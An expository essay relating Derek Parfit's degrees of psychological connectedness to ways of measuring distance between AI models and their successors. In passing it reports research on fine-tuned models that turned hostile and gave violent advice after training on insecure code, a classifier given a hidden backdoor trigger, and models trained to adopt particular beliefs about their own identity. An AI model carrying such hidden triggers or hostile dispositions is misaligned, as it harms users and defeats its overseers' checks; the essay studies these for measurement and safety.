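# Distances between neural network models as measures of Parfit's psychological connectedness

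## Parfit's degrees of connectedness and the successors of a model

Psychological connectedness is the British philosopher Derek Parfit's term for the direct links between a person's mind at different times, such as a memory of an earlier experience or a belief or character trait that lasts. Parfit (1942–2017) used the idea to explain what makes someone the same person over the years. He held that personal identity consists only in these psychological links and physical facts about the brain and body. He also thought that the links can hold to any degree and that they, rather than identity itself, are what matters in survival.

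Developers replace their AI models often, and each new version resembles the last to some degree. Machine-learning researchers have many ways to measure this resemblance. Some compare the numbers inside two networks, and others compare the networks' answers or the tasks they can do. Parfit said that connectedness comes in degrees but gave no way to measure them. A natural question is whether one of these measures, or some combination of them, could do so for models and make "degree of connectedness" a definite quantity.

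### Connectedness and continuity

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit listed three "direct" relations: between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Connectedness is the holding of such relations over time. By 1984 he had widened the list to include beliefs, desires and any other psychological feature that a person continues to have.

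The theory grew out of John Locke's suggestion that memory of past experiences makes a person the same person. Taken strictly, this fails because people forget. Someone who cannot remember putting on a shirt this morning still put it on. Parfit solved this by appealing to overlapping chains of memory. If on every day of the past twenty years a person remembered something of the day before, such a chain covers the whole period, even if no single memory does.

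Psychological connections between two parts of a life can vary, as Parfit put it, "in strength and number". Number is easier to picture than strength. A person today might have several thousand direct connections to the same person yesterday or, after some catastrophe, only one. As for strength, a person can remember something vividly or only in outline, and can live by a conviction or keep only a phrase that came from it. Parfit gave no rule for weighing a few strong connections against many weak ones, and anyone who wants a single figure for connectedness will need one.

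Parfit called connectedness strong when there is enough of it, and suggested half the connections that hold over a day in nearly everyone's life as the threshold. Continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), but strong connectedness is not. A woman of fifty is strongly connected to herself yesterday, who was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back for twenty years, yet few direct connections link her to herself at thirty. Parfit therefore could not let identity consist in connectedness. He used continuity instead, which is transitive because chains can join end to end, and added a condition on causes and another that no one else is equally continuous with the original. Connectedness doesn't need this last condition, which makes it suitable for AI models, since a single model may have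 hundreds of offspring at once.

Philosophers disagree about whether continuity, like connectedness, has degrees. In 1973 Parfit compared continuity to kinship. All relatives are equally "related", but they can be close or distant. Likewise, continuity either holds or does not, but what it consists in holds to different degrees. David Brink argued that continuity itself is stronger when the links in the chain are stronger. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, objects that only relations that simply hold or fail to hold can be transitive in the ordinary sense, so a continuity with degrees could not be. He suggests that the nearest workable version is a family of continuity relations, each with its own threshold for the links, in which case how continuous a life is would depend entirely on its weakest link.

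Steuwer thinks this gives the wrong answer. St Paul's life contains one sharp break, his conversion on the road to Damascus. An erratic person might change direction many times, never as sharply as Paul, and end up very far from where she began. On the threshold view, her life is more continuous than Paul's. Steuwer finds this hard to believe and concludes that continuity is best treated as on or off. The same puzzle arises when we compare a line of models that had one drastic retraining with a line that had forty modest updates.

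Parfit cared about degrees of connectedness because he thought moral claims might vary with them. He suggested that a convict only weakly connected to the man who committed the crime decades ago deserves less punishment, and perhaps none if the connections are very weak. Steuwer doubts that concern for a later self weakens along with the connections. He argues that someone who learns she will develop Alzheimer's disease and then be tortured has every reason to be as horrified as if she were going to keep her memories. She very much wants to keep the connections, but losing them would not make the victim a stranger to her. If he is right, an exact figure for connectedness would measure something people value in a life but would not settle how much they should care about whoever comes later.

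### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit's best-known argument about degrees uses three ranges of imaginary cases. In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon has many switches, each of which removes a few of the patient's memories, adds a few apparent memories of Napoleon's life, or moves one trait toward Napoleon's. It is hard to believe that any single switch could end the patient's existence, so the patient seems to survive them all, even when no psychological connection remains. In the Physical Spectrum, the person's psychology stays the same, but scientists replace some of the cells in their brain and body with exact duplicates. They replace 1% of the cells in one case, and 50%, 99% and finally all of them in others. By the same reasoning, the person survives total replacement. Together, the two ranges seem to show that neither psychological nor physical continuity is necessary for survival.

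In Parfit's Combined Spectrum, physical and psychological connectedness vary together. At the near end, scientists do nothing. In the next case, they replace a few of a person's cells with cells that are not exact duplicates. The person who wakes up lacks some of the original's memories, has a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life, has eyes a little more like hers and, unlike the original, enjoys acting. Further along, the scientists replace more cells, and the person who wakes up has fewer connections to the original and more to Garbo as she was at thirty. Near the far end, only a few of the original's habits and memories are left. At the far end, the scientists destroy the original brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

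This time nobody can reply that the original person survives in every case, because nothing connects that person with the replica of Garbo. Two replies remain. One is that there is a sharp borderline, so that the original wakes up in one case and someone else wakes up in the next. Parfit found this very hard to believe. Neighboring cases differ by a few cells and one small psychological change, which seems too little to make the difference between life and death, and no evidence could show where the line fell. Running the cases would not help, because although one patient would be the first in the range to wake up believing that he or she was not the original, that belief would not settle whether it was true.

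Parfit accepted the other reply, that in the central cases the question "Will that be me?" is empty, like the question whether a shrinking pile of sand is still a heap. In the earlier paper Parfit had compared persons with nations. It may be unclear whether the same English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once historians know which continuities weakened and how far, there is no further fact to find. They may still divide the nation's history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England, and Parfit thought a life could be divided into "successive selves" in much the same way. Version numbers divide a model's history similarly.

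Parfit held that a patient facing an operation in the middle of the range could still know exactly what was going to happen, including how far the resulting person would be connected to the patient and which connections would hold. The indeterminacy is in whether the word "me" applies to that person, not in the degree of connectedness. But Parfit could stipulate the degree, because in his story the surgeons choose how many switches to flip and how many cells to replace. Nobody has set the degree of connectedness between two AI models, so someone has to find it out.

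### What a network consists of, and how a successor comes about

A neural network is a long chain of fairly simple computations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as

f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1

where each f is a layer and L is the number of layers. The bottom layer takes in the input as a list of numbers and turns it into another list, the next layer works on that, and so on to the top. What each layer does depends on its weights, also called parameters. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that, together with the architecture (the plan of layers and their connections), fix what the network computes.

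When a network processes an input, each neuron in a layer takes a value called its activation. The activations in a layer together form that layer's representation of the input. For N inputs and a layer of D neurons, the representations form a table with N rows and D columns, which a researcher can compare with the corresponding table from another network. The table depends on which inputs the researcher picked. The top layer gives the output. In a network that sorts pictures, the output is a score for each category. In a language model, it is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write a text, the software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

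A network's weights determine its representations and outputs for any input, but different weights can produce the same outputs. Reordering the neurons of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves what the network computes unchanged, though it may change nearly every entry in the weight file. Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar gap between representations and outputs. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But two networks with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar representations. Two models may therefore be close by one measure and far apart by another, and both results can be correct.

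Developers make a successor, a later model that replaces or continues an earlier one, in three main ways. They can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. They can resume the original training and run it for longer. Or they can train a model from new random weights, often with a different architecture and partly different text. Only the first two methods connect the old weights to the new ones through an unbroken series of adjustments.

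Parfit expected most operations in the Combined Spectrum to remain technically impossible. But anyone with the weights of two networks of the same architecture can do something similar in a few lines of code, replacing one network's weights with the other's 1% at a time. The intermediate networks may not work, and the percentage of weights replaced is not a degree of psychological connectedness, just as the percentage of cells replaced in a person would not be.

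How a developer made a successor is also a poor guide to how much of the old character it has. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Anthropic shapes its Claude models after a written constitution that describes a character and a set of values. A developer can use the same description to train a new model from scratch and get something that behaves much like the old one. Conversely, fine-tuning can change a model's character even when the result is very close to the original in lineage and amount of training. Beckmann and Butlin describe a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers fine-tuned on 6,000 samples of insecure computer code. It began to express anti-human views and give violent recommendations in reply to questions unrelated to code, while a comparison model fine-tuned on secure code did not.

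### What could connect two models

Memory of experiences, which Locke put at the center, is the least promising source of connectedness between a model and its successors. A conversation leaves traces in a person's brain but not in the weights of an ordinary language model, which stay fixed while the model is in use. The model keeps a conversation only as text and temporary activations. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, the network stores vectors for each token it processes and draws on them for every later prediction. In Llama 3 70B, which they put at no more than a twentieth of the size of frontier systems, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. These links are a rich set of connections within one conversation, but a different model cannot use them, because the stored vectors mean something only in relation to the weights that produced them.

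Intentions probably do not carry over from one model to another either. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found that a feature for the word "rabbit" became active before the model had begun the second line. The feature then steered the choice of words until the line ended with "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin, who use this example, regard this as something like an intention. If another model takes over after the words "His hunger", it reads the transcript from the beginning and builds up its own activations. The first model's plan has probably been lost by then, and the new model may well finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit".

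An operator can give a successor its predecessor's stored notes and transcripts, and a developer can include old conversations in the successor's training data. The successor then receives a record, which is closer to a diary than to a memory. Whether such a record could count as a psychological connection depends on which causes one allows a connection to have. Parfit distinguished narrower and wider versions of his view on this point.

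Models may still have some psychological connections. Parfit noted that most people with amnesia lose the memories of their experiences but keep many facts and skills, such as how to speak or swim. He thought continuity of character might suffice for survival even without any memory, and he said that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. In a model, retained knowledge can plausibly stand in for lasting beliefs, retained skills for know-how, and dispositions for character and desire. Dispositions are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering the user.

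Psychological connections are hard to count. The knowledge that Paris is the capital of France could be one belief, or it could include others about France, cities and governments. Parfit used "several thousand" connections as an illustration, so he never had to list them. A test with 5,000 questions gives an exact number of answers that two models share, but that number depends on how the test's writers divided knowledge into questions.

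Researchers also disagree about what, if anything, has the psychology. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the thread of a conversation rather than to the abstract model. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, ascribe mental states to the character that emerges between user and model. Others deny that language models have any psychology.

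Researchers can compare the knowledge and dispositions of two models without settling this dispute, provided they use those words functionally, as names for what a network reliably does. The dispute even creates a use for such comparisons. Keeling and Street leave open whether a character could persist when the conversation passes to a model with different weights but "sufficiently similar" dispositions, such as a smaller model trained to imitate the first, but they don't say how similar is sufficient.

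Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, give good reason not to rely on what models say about their own identity. Parfit distrusted his waking patients' beliefs about who they were, and Hao and Ho show that fine-tuning can change a model's beliefs about itself. They wrote five definitions of what a model's "I" might refer to (its weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences) and fine-tuned five open-weight models on each, using 1,200 short dialogues per definition. They then told each model that an identical deployment existed elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. Before this training, the models said yes in fewer than 1% of responses. Afterwards, models trained to identify with their weights said yes in 70%, those trained to identify with their preferences in 83%, and those trained to identify with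 the running process never did. The answers follow the definition the researchers trained in, and shared history plays no part in them, whether it lasted six hours or six months.

The definitions are all-or-nothing. On the weights definition, any change to the parameter values, even a single step of fine-tuning, produces a different individual. On the family definition, the self is the whole lineage, which continues however much any one member changes. Parfit's connectedness comes in degrees between these extremes, so a distance might be useful for measuring it.

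### Metrics, and four questions for every measure

A metric is a distance that behaves like distance on a map. It is zero between a thing and itself and never between two different things. It is the same in both directions. And going by way of a third place is never shorter than going directly, a condition that mathematicians call the triangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

Unlike a metric, a pseudometric can be zero between different things. According to Klabunde and colleagues, researchers who compare representations usually require only that the distance be zero exactly when the two representations are equivalent under a chosen set of transformations, such as reordering the neurons. A measure is invariant to a transformation that does not change its value.

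Metrics reproduce the structure of Parfit's two relations, connectedness and continuity, surprisingly well. We can call two models strongly connected if the distance between them is at most some threshold t. If B lies within t of A, and C within t of B, the triangle inequality guarantees only that C lies within 2t of A, so strong connectedness is not transitive. After ten such steps, the tenth successor may lie anywhere up to 10t from the original. It is still continuous with the original, because each model in the chain is strongly connected to the next.

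Distances also fit connectedness less well in that they usually count what a successor adds, whereas connectedness counts what carries over. Suppose an old model can answer 1,000 questions and its successor can answer those and 9,000 more. The successor has lost nothing, but the two share only a tenth of the questions that at least one of them can answer, so a distance based on that overlap would place them far apart. The same problem arises when a child grows into a learned adult. Because a metric is symmetric, it also gives the same distance whether the successor gained 9,000 answers or lost them. Anyone who reads a small distance as high connectedness has to decide first whether growth should lower connectedness.

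Four questions help to judge any proposed measure.

1. **Does it give zero for the same thing?** The answer depends on what counts as the same: an exact copy of the file, a network with its neurons in another order, or any network that gives the same answers. A measure can fail by separating models that ought to count as the same, and also by merging models that plainly differ.

2. **Does it track psychological features?** The figure should move when knowledge, dispositions or skills change and stay put when only the bookkeeping does. The model fine-tuned on insecure code is a useful test case, since a small amount of further training altered its conduct on subjects far from programming.

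3. **Does it have a meaningful unit?** On a map, four kilometers is twice two kilometers wherever one measures. If a score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, it may be that the models are twice as different in some respect, or merely that this pair ranks as more different than the other. Talk of one successor being "half as connected" as another requires the former.

4. **Can it compare any two models?** Subtracting one set of weights from another presupposes matching architectures. Some measures of representations need layers of equal width. Comparing outputs requires no access to the inside of either network, but it does require the same inputs and a common set of possible answers.

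## Distance between the weights of two models

The most literal way to compare a model with its successor is to subtract one set of weights from the other. This works for a fine-tuned model because it has the same number of weights as the original. The distance between the two sets does not depend on test questions or any other choice of inputs.

### Three formulas

Let θ_A be the old model's weights, written out in a fixed order, and θ_B the successor's weights in the same order. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension for each weight:

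d(A, B) = ‖θ_A − θ_B‖ = √( Σᵢ (θ_A,i − θ_B,i)² )

This is a true metric on lists of weights. Its size depends on how many weights there are and how large they are, so a distance of 5 may be enormous in a small network and negligible in a large one. The relative distance corrects for this by dividing by the length of the old list:

d_rel(A, B) = ‖θ_A − θ_B‖ / ‖θ_A‖

A relative distance of 0.01 means that the change is 1% as long as the original list. The result can differ if one divides by the new model's length instead, so the relative distance is not symmetric. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only the directions in which the two lists point:

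cos(A, B) = (θ_A · θ_B) / (‖θ_A‖ ‖θ_B‖)

The cosine similarity of two models' weight vectors is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers who want a distance usually use 1 − cos, which can violate the triangle inequality, although the angle itself does not.

A very small network is enough to see how these formulas behave. It takes one number x and has two ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes its input on if the input is positive and gives zero otherwise. The neurons have input weights 1 and 3 and output weights 2 and 1:

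f(x) = 2 · ReLU(1 · x) + 1 · ReLU(3 · x)

The network outputs 2 + 3 = 5 for input 1. Its weights are (1, 3, 2, 1), a vector with Euclidean length √15, or about 3.87. The table compares this network with three altered versions.

| Change to the network | New weights | Euclidean distance | Relative distance | Cosine similarity | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | (3, 1, 1, 2) | 3.16 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 5 |
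| Multiply the first neuron's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10 | (10, 3, 0.2, 1) | 9.18 | 2.37 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Raise the second output weight from 1 to 1.5 | (1, 3, 2, 1.5) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 6.5 |

The first two changes leave the output the same for every input, yet they move the weights by √10 and by more than 9. The third moves the weights by only 0.5 but raises the output from 5 to 6.5. All three formulas therefore rank the changes in the wrong order as measures of how differently the networks behave.

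The distance between the first and last models in a line of successors depends on the directions of the updates as well as their sizes. In a space with billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so forty updates in unrelated directions, each 1% as long as the original weight list, move the weights only about 6% of that length from the start (√40 is about 6.3). Forty such updates in the same direction move them 40%. Forty small updates can count as more change than one large retraining if their lengths are added up, but as less if only the distance from the first model to the last is measured.

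### Networks that differ only in their bookkeeping

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer does not change the function a network computes. If the matrix P reorders the neurons of one layer, replacing that layer's weight matrix W₁ with PW₁ and the next layer's W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the output unchanged, because PᵀP is the identity. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for just ten neurons, and the number for a whole network is the product over all its hidden layers. Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging* that two training runs that learn the same function will generally order their neurons differently, so their weights look far apart even though the networks may not be.

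Rescaling, the second row of the table, leaves a network's output unchanged because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. The factor c can be arbitrarily large, so the Euclidean distance between two ReLU networks that compute the same function has no upper limit.

Reordering and rescaling are the best-known parameter symmetries, or changes to a network's weights that preserve its function, but there are others. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogs them for networks with one hidden layer. In networks that use tanh instead of ReLU, one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. A group of neurons may cancel one another out. One neuron may also be able to replace several. In the example above, both neurons switch on when x is positive, so a single neuron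 with input weight 1 and output weight 5 would compute the same function.

Theiss and colleagues also give a test for whether such changes can turn one network into another. For ReLU networks, the test groups the neurons that switch on or off at the same boundary. For each group, it multiplies the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its output weights and adds up the results. Two networks are equivalent if these sums and a leftover linear part match. In the example, the sum is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. It is still 5 after the swap, after the rescaling (10 × 0.2 + 3 × 1) and for the single-neuron version, but it becomes 6.5 when the second output weight rises to 1.5. The test is exact, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer and covers networks far simpler than a language model.

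### The distance left after alignment

An obvious repair is to put the neurons of the two networks in matching order before measuring:

d_align(A, B) = min_π ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖

Here π runs over all the ways to reorder the second network's neurons. Finding the best order for a whole network is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2023) popularized good approximate searches and described three. The first pairs neurons that respond alike to the same data. The second pairs neurons with similar weights, one layer at a time, and needs no data. The third trains the ordering itself until the average of the two networks performs well.

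In the small example, alignment reduces the distance to the swapped network from 3.16 to zero and leaves the network with the raised output weight 0.5 away, as it should. Alignment does not undo the rescaling, so even the best reordering leaves a distance of 7.4 between two networks with identical outputs.

Alignment removes little of the distance between real networks. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, then searched for the reordering of neurons that brought each pair closest. For VGG11, a network that sorts small color photographs into ten categories, reordering reduced the distance by less than 7%, from about 800 to 746. For simpler networks that recognize handwritten digits, it reduced the distance by about 20%, from 81 to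 65.

Ito and colleagues explain this by splitting each weight matrix into directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Across ten networks trained from different random starts, the strengths in the hidden layers were nearly identical and only the directions differed. Reordering mainly lines up the strongest directions, which affect the output most. Most of the remaining distance presumably comes from weaker directions that have little effect on the output.

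Pairwise alignment can also accumulate errors along a chain of models. An exact search would respect the triangle inequality, because reordering neurons does not change any lengths, but practical searches do not guarantee this. Crisostomi used Git Re-Basin to map a model A onto B, the result onto C, and that result back onto A. The final model differed from the original A by an error of about 41, and its weights lay in a different region of good solutions. Crisostomi's own method instead maps every model to one shared ordering, which reduces this error to zero. Tracing continuity through a long series of separately trained models would need a method like this, because otherwise alignment errors would be counted as change between the models.

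### Blending two networks

If two networks have the same architecture, one can also average them and see whether the average still works. Two networks are linearly mode connected if every blend on the straight line between them does the task about as well as they do. The loss L is the error that training tries to reduce, and the loss barrier is the largest rise in it along the way:

B(A, B) = max_λ [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

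where λ runs from 0 to 1. A barrier near zero means that the networks are connected. In the small example, halfway between the original and its swapped twin lies a network with weights (2, 2, 1.5, 1.5). For input 1 it gives 6, although both of its parents give 5. Networks that compute exactly the same function can therefore have a faulty average, and reordering the neurons first cures it.

Moving gradually from one model's weights to another's gives a better-behaved version of Parfit's Combined Spectrum than replacing weights 1% at a time. When the two models are connected in weight space, every point between them is a working network, though the network 30% of the way along need not have 30% of the second model's dispositions.

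Two models are more likely to be connected if they share part of their training. Crisostomi describes an experiment in which Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network and went on training the two copies on the same data in different random orders. If the network was copied after an early stage of training, the copies ended up connected. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base also tend to be connected, partly because pretraining has already fixed which neuron does what. A low barrier might therefore seem a good sign that two models are closely related.

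Results from very wide networks undermine that reading. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that independently trained networks become linearly connected without any reordering if they are wide enough, provided one also adjusts how sharply the blend turns its scores into probabilities. It attributes this to each layer of the blend producing a weighted sum of the two original layers' outputs, which makes the blend act like an ensemble of the two networks. Networks with no psychological connection can form an ensemble, so a low barrier shows that two networks can be combined in one set of weights without interfering with each other. This is much weaker than showing that one continues the other's psychology.

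### From a change in weights to a change in outputs

For small changes, there is an exact account of which movements in weight space matter. Suppose a model with weights θ gives output y with probability p_θ(y), and training moves the weights by a small amount Δ. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is the average of

log p_θ(y) − log p_θ+Δ(y)

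over outputs y drawn from the old model. To see how it depends on Δ, expand the second logarithm around the old weights:

log p_θ+Δ(y) ≈ log p_θ(y) + Δᵀg(y) + ½ ΔᵀH(y)Δ

Here g(y) is the list of first derivatives of log p_θ(y), one for each weight, and H(y) is the table of second derivatives. The probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so a change in the weights that raises some must lower others by the same total. It follows that g(y) averages to zero over the old model's outputs, and the middle term drops out. Differentiating the same fact once more shows that H(y) averages to −F, where F is the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ. What remains is

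KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix. For a model with many possible inputs, F is also an average over those inputs. If F were the identity matrix, the divergence would be half the squared Euclidean distance. In practice, F weights some directions heavily and others hardly at all, whereas Euclidean distance weights all directions equally.

The small network can serve as a check on the formula. If its output for input 1 is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the true divergence is half the squared change in output. The output's sensitivities to the four weights (1, 3, 2, 1) are 2, 1, 1 and 3. For an increase of 0.5 in the last weight, the formula predicts a shift in output of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and a divergence of 1.125, which is exactly right. For a small rescaling that adds 0.01 to the first neuron's input weight and subtracts 0.02 from its output weight, it predicts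 a shift of 2 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.02 = 0, which is right apart from a tiny remainder. Swapping the neurons changes the four weights by +2, −2, −1 and +1, so the formula predicts a shift of 4 and a divergence of 8, but both are actually zero.

The formula fails for the swap because it assumes that the sensitivities stay the same throughout the movement, and over a distance of 3.16 they don't. The distance at which it stops holding depends on how sharply the function bends near the old weights. Ito and colleagues tested a similar second-order expansion on their aligned pairs of networks, using it to predict the loss barrier rather than KL divergence. Halfway between the two VGG11 networks, it predicted a rise in loss of about 3, but the measured rise was 0.035. For ResNet20, another image classifier, it predicted 7.5, but the measured rise was 0.17. It came close only for the handwritten digits.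 A light fine-tune may well stay within the range where such expansions work, but separately trained models almost certainly don't.

F is also impractical to write down, since for a model with seven billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Averaging (Δᵀg)² over sampled outputs gives an estimate of ΔᵀFΔ without writing out F, but anyone who can run both models can measure the divergence between their outputs directly. The formula is more useful for explaining why equal distances in weight space have such different effects on outputs.

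### Comparing functions through their weights

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough recent attempt at a comparison that accounts for the symmetries. They want a measure that needs no dataset, ignores every change to the weights that does not change the function, and is fast enough for large networks. They acknowledge that ordinary networks do not seem to allow such a measure, so they modify the networks.

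Their networks have no ReLU. A neuron in them multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. With a single input x, one neuron might compute (2x)(3x) and another (1x)(6x). The weights differ, but both neurons compute 6x². Because every step is a multiplication or an addition, the whole network is one large polynomial, and its coefficients can be arranged in a block of numbers called a tensor. For one layer with input weights L and R and output weights D, the coefficients are

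A_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj

where k labels the output, i and j label two inputs, and h runs over the neurons. The product of input 3 and input 5 is the same as the product of input 5 and input 3, so one averages A_kij with A_kji. After that step, two such layers have equal coefficients exactly when they compute the same function.

Tensor similarity is a cosine between these coefficients:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖_M ‖B‖_M)

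The matrix M sets how much each coefficient counts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose it so that the numerator equals the average product of the two networks' outputs over all inputs drawn from a normal (bell-curve) distribution. The score therefore compares the networks' behavior on all these inputs without running either network. For deep networks the full tensor would be too large to store, so they work through the layers one at a time and keep only a small table from each. The score is 1 if and only if one network's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's. A network whose outputs are always double another's would count as the same, even though its predictions would be more confident.

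The researchers' main test used a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a specific signal. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers and then added images with a small black diamond in one corner, all labeled "9". The network learned to classify images with the diamond as "9" 96% of the time, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. The researchers compared saved versions of the network from before and after the backdoor, and scored each measure by how much more similar it rated versions from the same group than versions from different groups. Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09, close to zero. The cosine of the raw weights gave 0.15, and tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the part of the tensor that produces the answer "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing about the diamond.

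A measure of connectedness would have to detect concealed dispositions, because a successor that has one is less like its predecessor than ordinary tests suggest. A measure based on weights can detect the difference without anyone guessing the trigger. However, the improvement over the plain cosine is modest, and this network had a single layer of the new kind.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught a classifier the digits in stages, then left "9" out of the training data for a while and later brought it back. For the answer "9", tensor similarity grouped the version that had forgotten the digit with the versions that had never learned it. The score therefore doesn't distinguish losing a skill from never having had it, which is correct for a measure of function. This also seems right for Parfit's connectedness, since a lost memory no longer connects a person to their earlier self.

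Tensor similarity was also tested on 101 versions of a language model saved during training. The model had two layers and about 2.9 million weights, tiny by current standards. The raw cosine separated only the earliest versions from the rest, while tensor similarity showed distinct phases throughout training. On a toy task with nine kinds of input, the correlation between tensor similarity and direct comparisons of outputs was above 0.9 for eight kinds and 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, one of the four inputs was always −10, so many weights never affected the answer but still counted in the score.

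This last result points to a problem that larger networks would also have. Inputs drawn from a bell curve are mostly noise, but people talk to language models in sentences. Two models might differ greatly on noise and hardly at all on anything a person would type. The most immediate obstacle, though, is that nearly all leading models use other activation functions, which don't allow this kind of algebra. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that their type of network can compete with the usual kind, but they acknowledge that developers may have no reason to adopt it.

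### Small changes with large effects, and the reverse

Work on cheap fine-tuning offers evidence of how little needs to change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At rank one, the smallest setting, each is a single list of numbers:

W′ = W + baᵀ

A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but a rank-one adapter for it has 8,000 numbers to train. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives a total of about 2.5 million trainable numbers for a rank-one adapter, less than 0.04% of the model's size.

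Rank-one adapters can substantially change a model's abilities and dispositions. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-weight model, given one such adapter trained on step-by-step solutions from DeepSeek R1, closed 73% to 90% of the gap in reasoning scores between the original model and a version with all its weights retrained. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) finds that rank one is enough to give a 14-billion-weight model the best combination of safe behavior and reasoning achieved in the study.

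In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, to adapt a model with eight billion weights. The model reached 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on example solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

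None of these figures measures how far the weights moved. A rank-one adapter can alter every entry of the matrix it is added to. The 13 numbers set the amounts of 13 fixed random patterns, and according to *How Low Can You Go*, the same amounts apply in every part of the model that the method adapts, so they shift weights throughout the network. The researchers have shown that a very short description can specify a large change in behavior. This probably works because the original model could already do most of what the task needed. If so, the 13 numbers bring out an existing ability and add little to what the model knows, and a successor made this way might be more closely connected to its predecessor than its test scores suggest.

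Drake and Eberstadt (2026) test size more directly in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code that turned GPT-4o hostile, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Another model judged 10.4% of the answers misaligned after training with a rank-one adapter, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% when training could change all the weights freely. Giving training more freedom to change the model did less damage to its general character.

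Drake and Eberstadt then checked whether the size of the update explained this. They repeated the full fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared Euclidean distance from the original weights, at several strengths. The strongest penalty reduced the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to zero, while misalignment on other subjects stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every strength. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice instead made about 22% of the answers misaligned. They attribute the pattern to how much room the method leaves for learning a separate solution to the narrow task, and to how close the data is to a hostile character the model already contains. The effect of rank did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, and the penalty test used a single training run. Even so, the drift in a model's dispositions after harmful fine-tuning clearly need not follow the distance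 between the weights.

Quantization is the standard example of a change that moves a model's weights considerably but affects its behavior little. To save memory, engineers round each weight to one of a few values, often only 16. Suppose the weights in a layer follow a bell curve and the 16 values are evenly spaced over three standard deviations on either side of the mean. Rounding then changes nearly every weight, typically by about 12% of a standard deviation, so the relative distance is about 0.12. People still routinely run quantized models and expect much the same answers, because rounding errors point in no particular direction and moving the weights in most directions changes the answers little. A fine-tune that changed a model's character could easily produce a smaller distance.

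The effect of a change to the weights therefore depends far more on its direction than on its length. Crisostomi describes how researchers subtract a base model's weights from a fine-tuned version's and call the difference a task vector. Adding the task vectors of two fine-tunes to the base can give one model both abilities. Subtracting the vector of a model trained on toxic text makes the base less toxic. Crisostomi also found that, in each layer, a few directions account for most of a task vector's effect, and that compressing the vector to those directions keeps 99% of the accuracy. A single distance between two models leaves out all of this information about direction.

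### The four questions

Weight distance is zero between exact copies of a model, but it is above zero between networks that compute the same function and differ only in the order or scale of their neurons. This is less of a problem for a fine-tuned successor, because small updates do not reorder a network's neurons. It is a serious problem for models trained from different random starts, and aligning their neurons only partly corrects it. Tensor similarity errs slightly in the other direction, because it treats a network as identical to one that always gives twice its scores.

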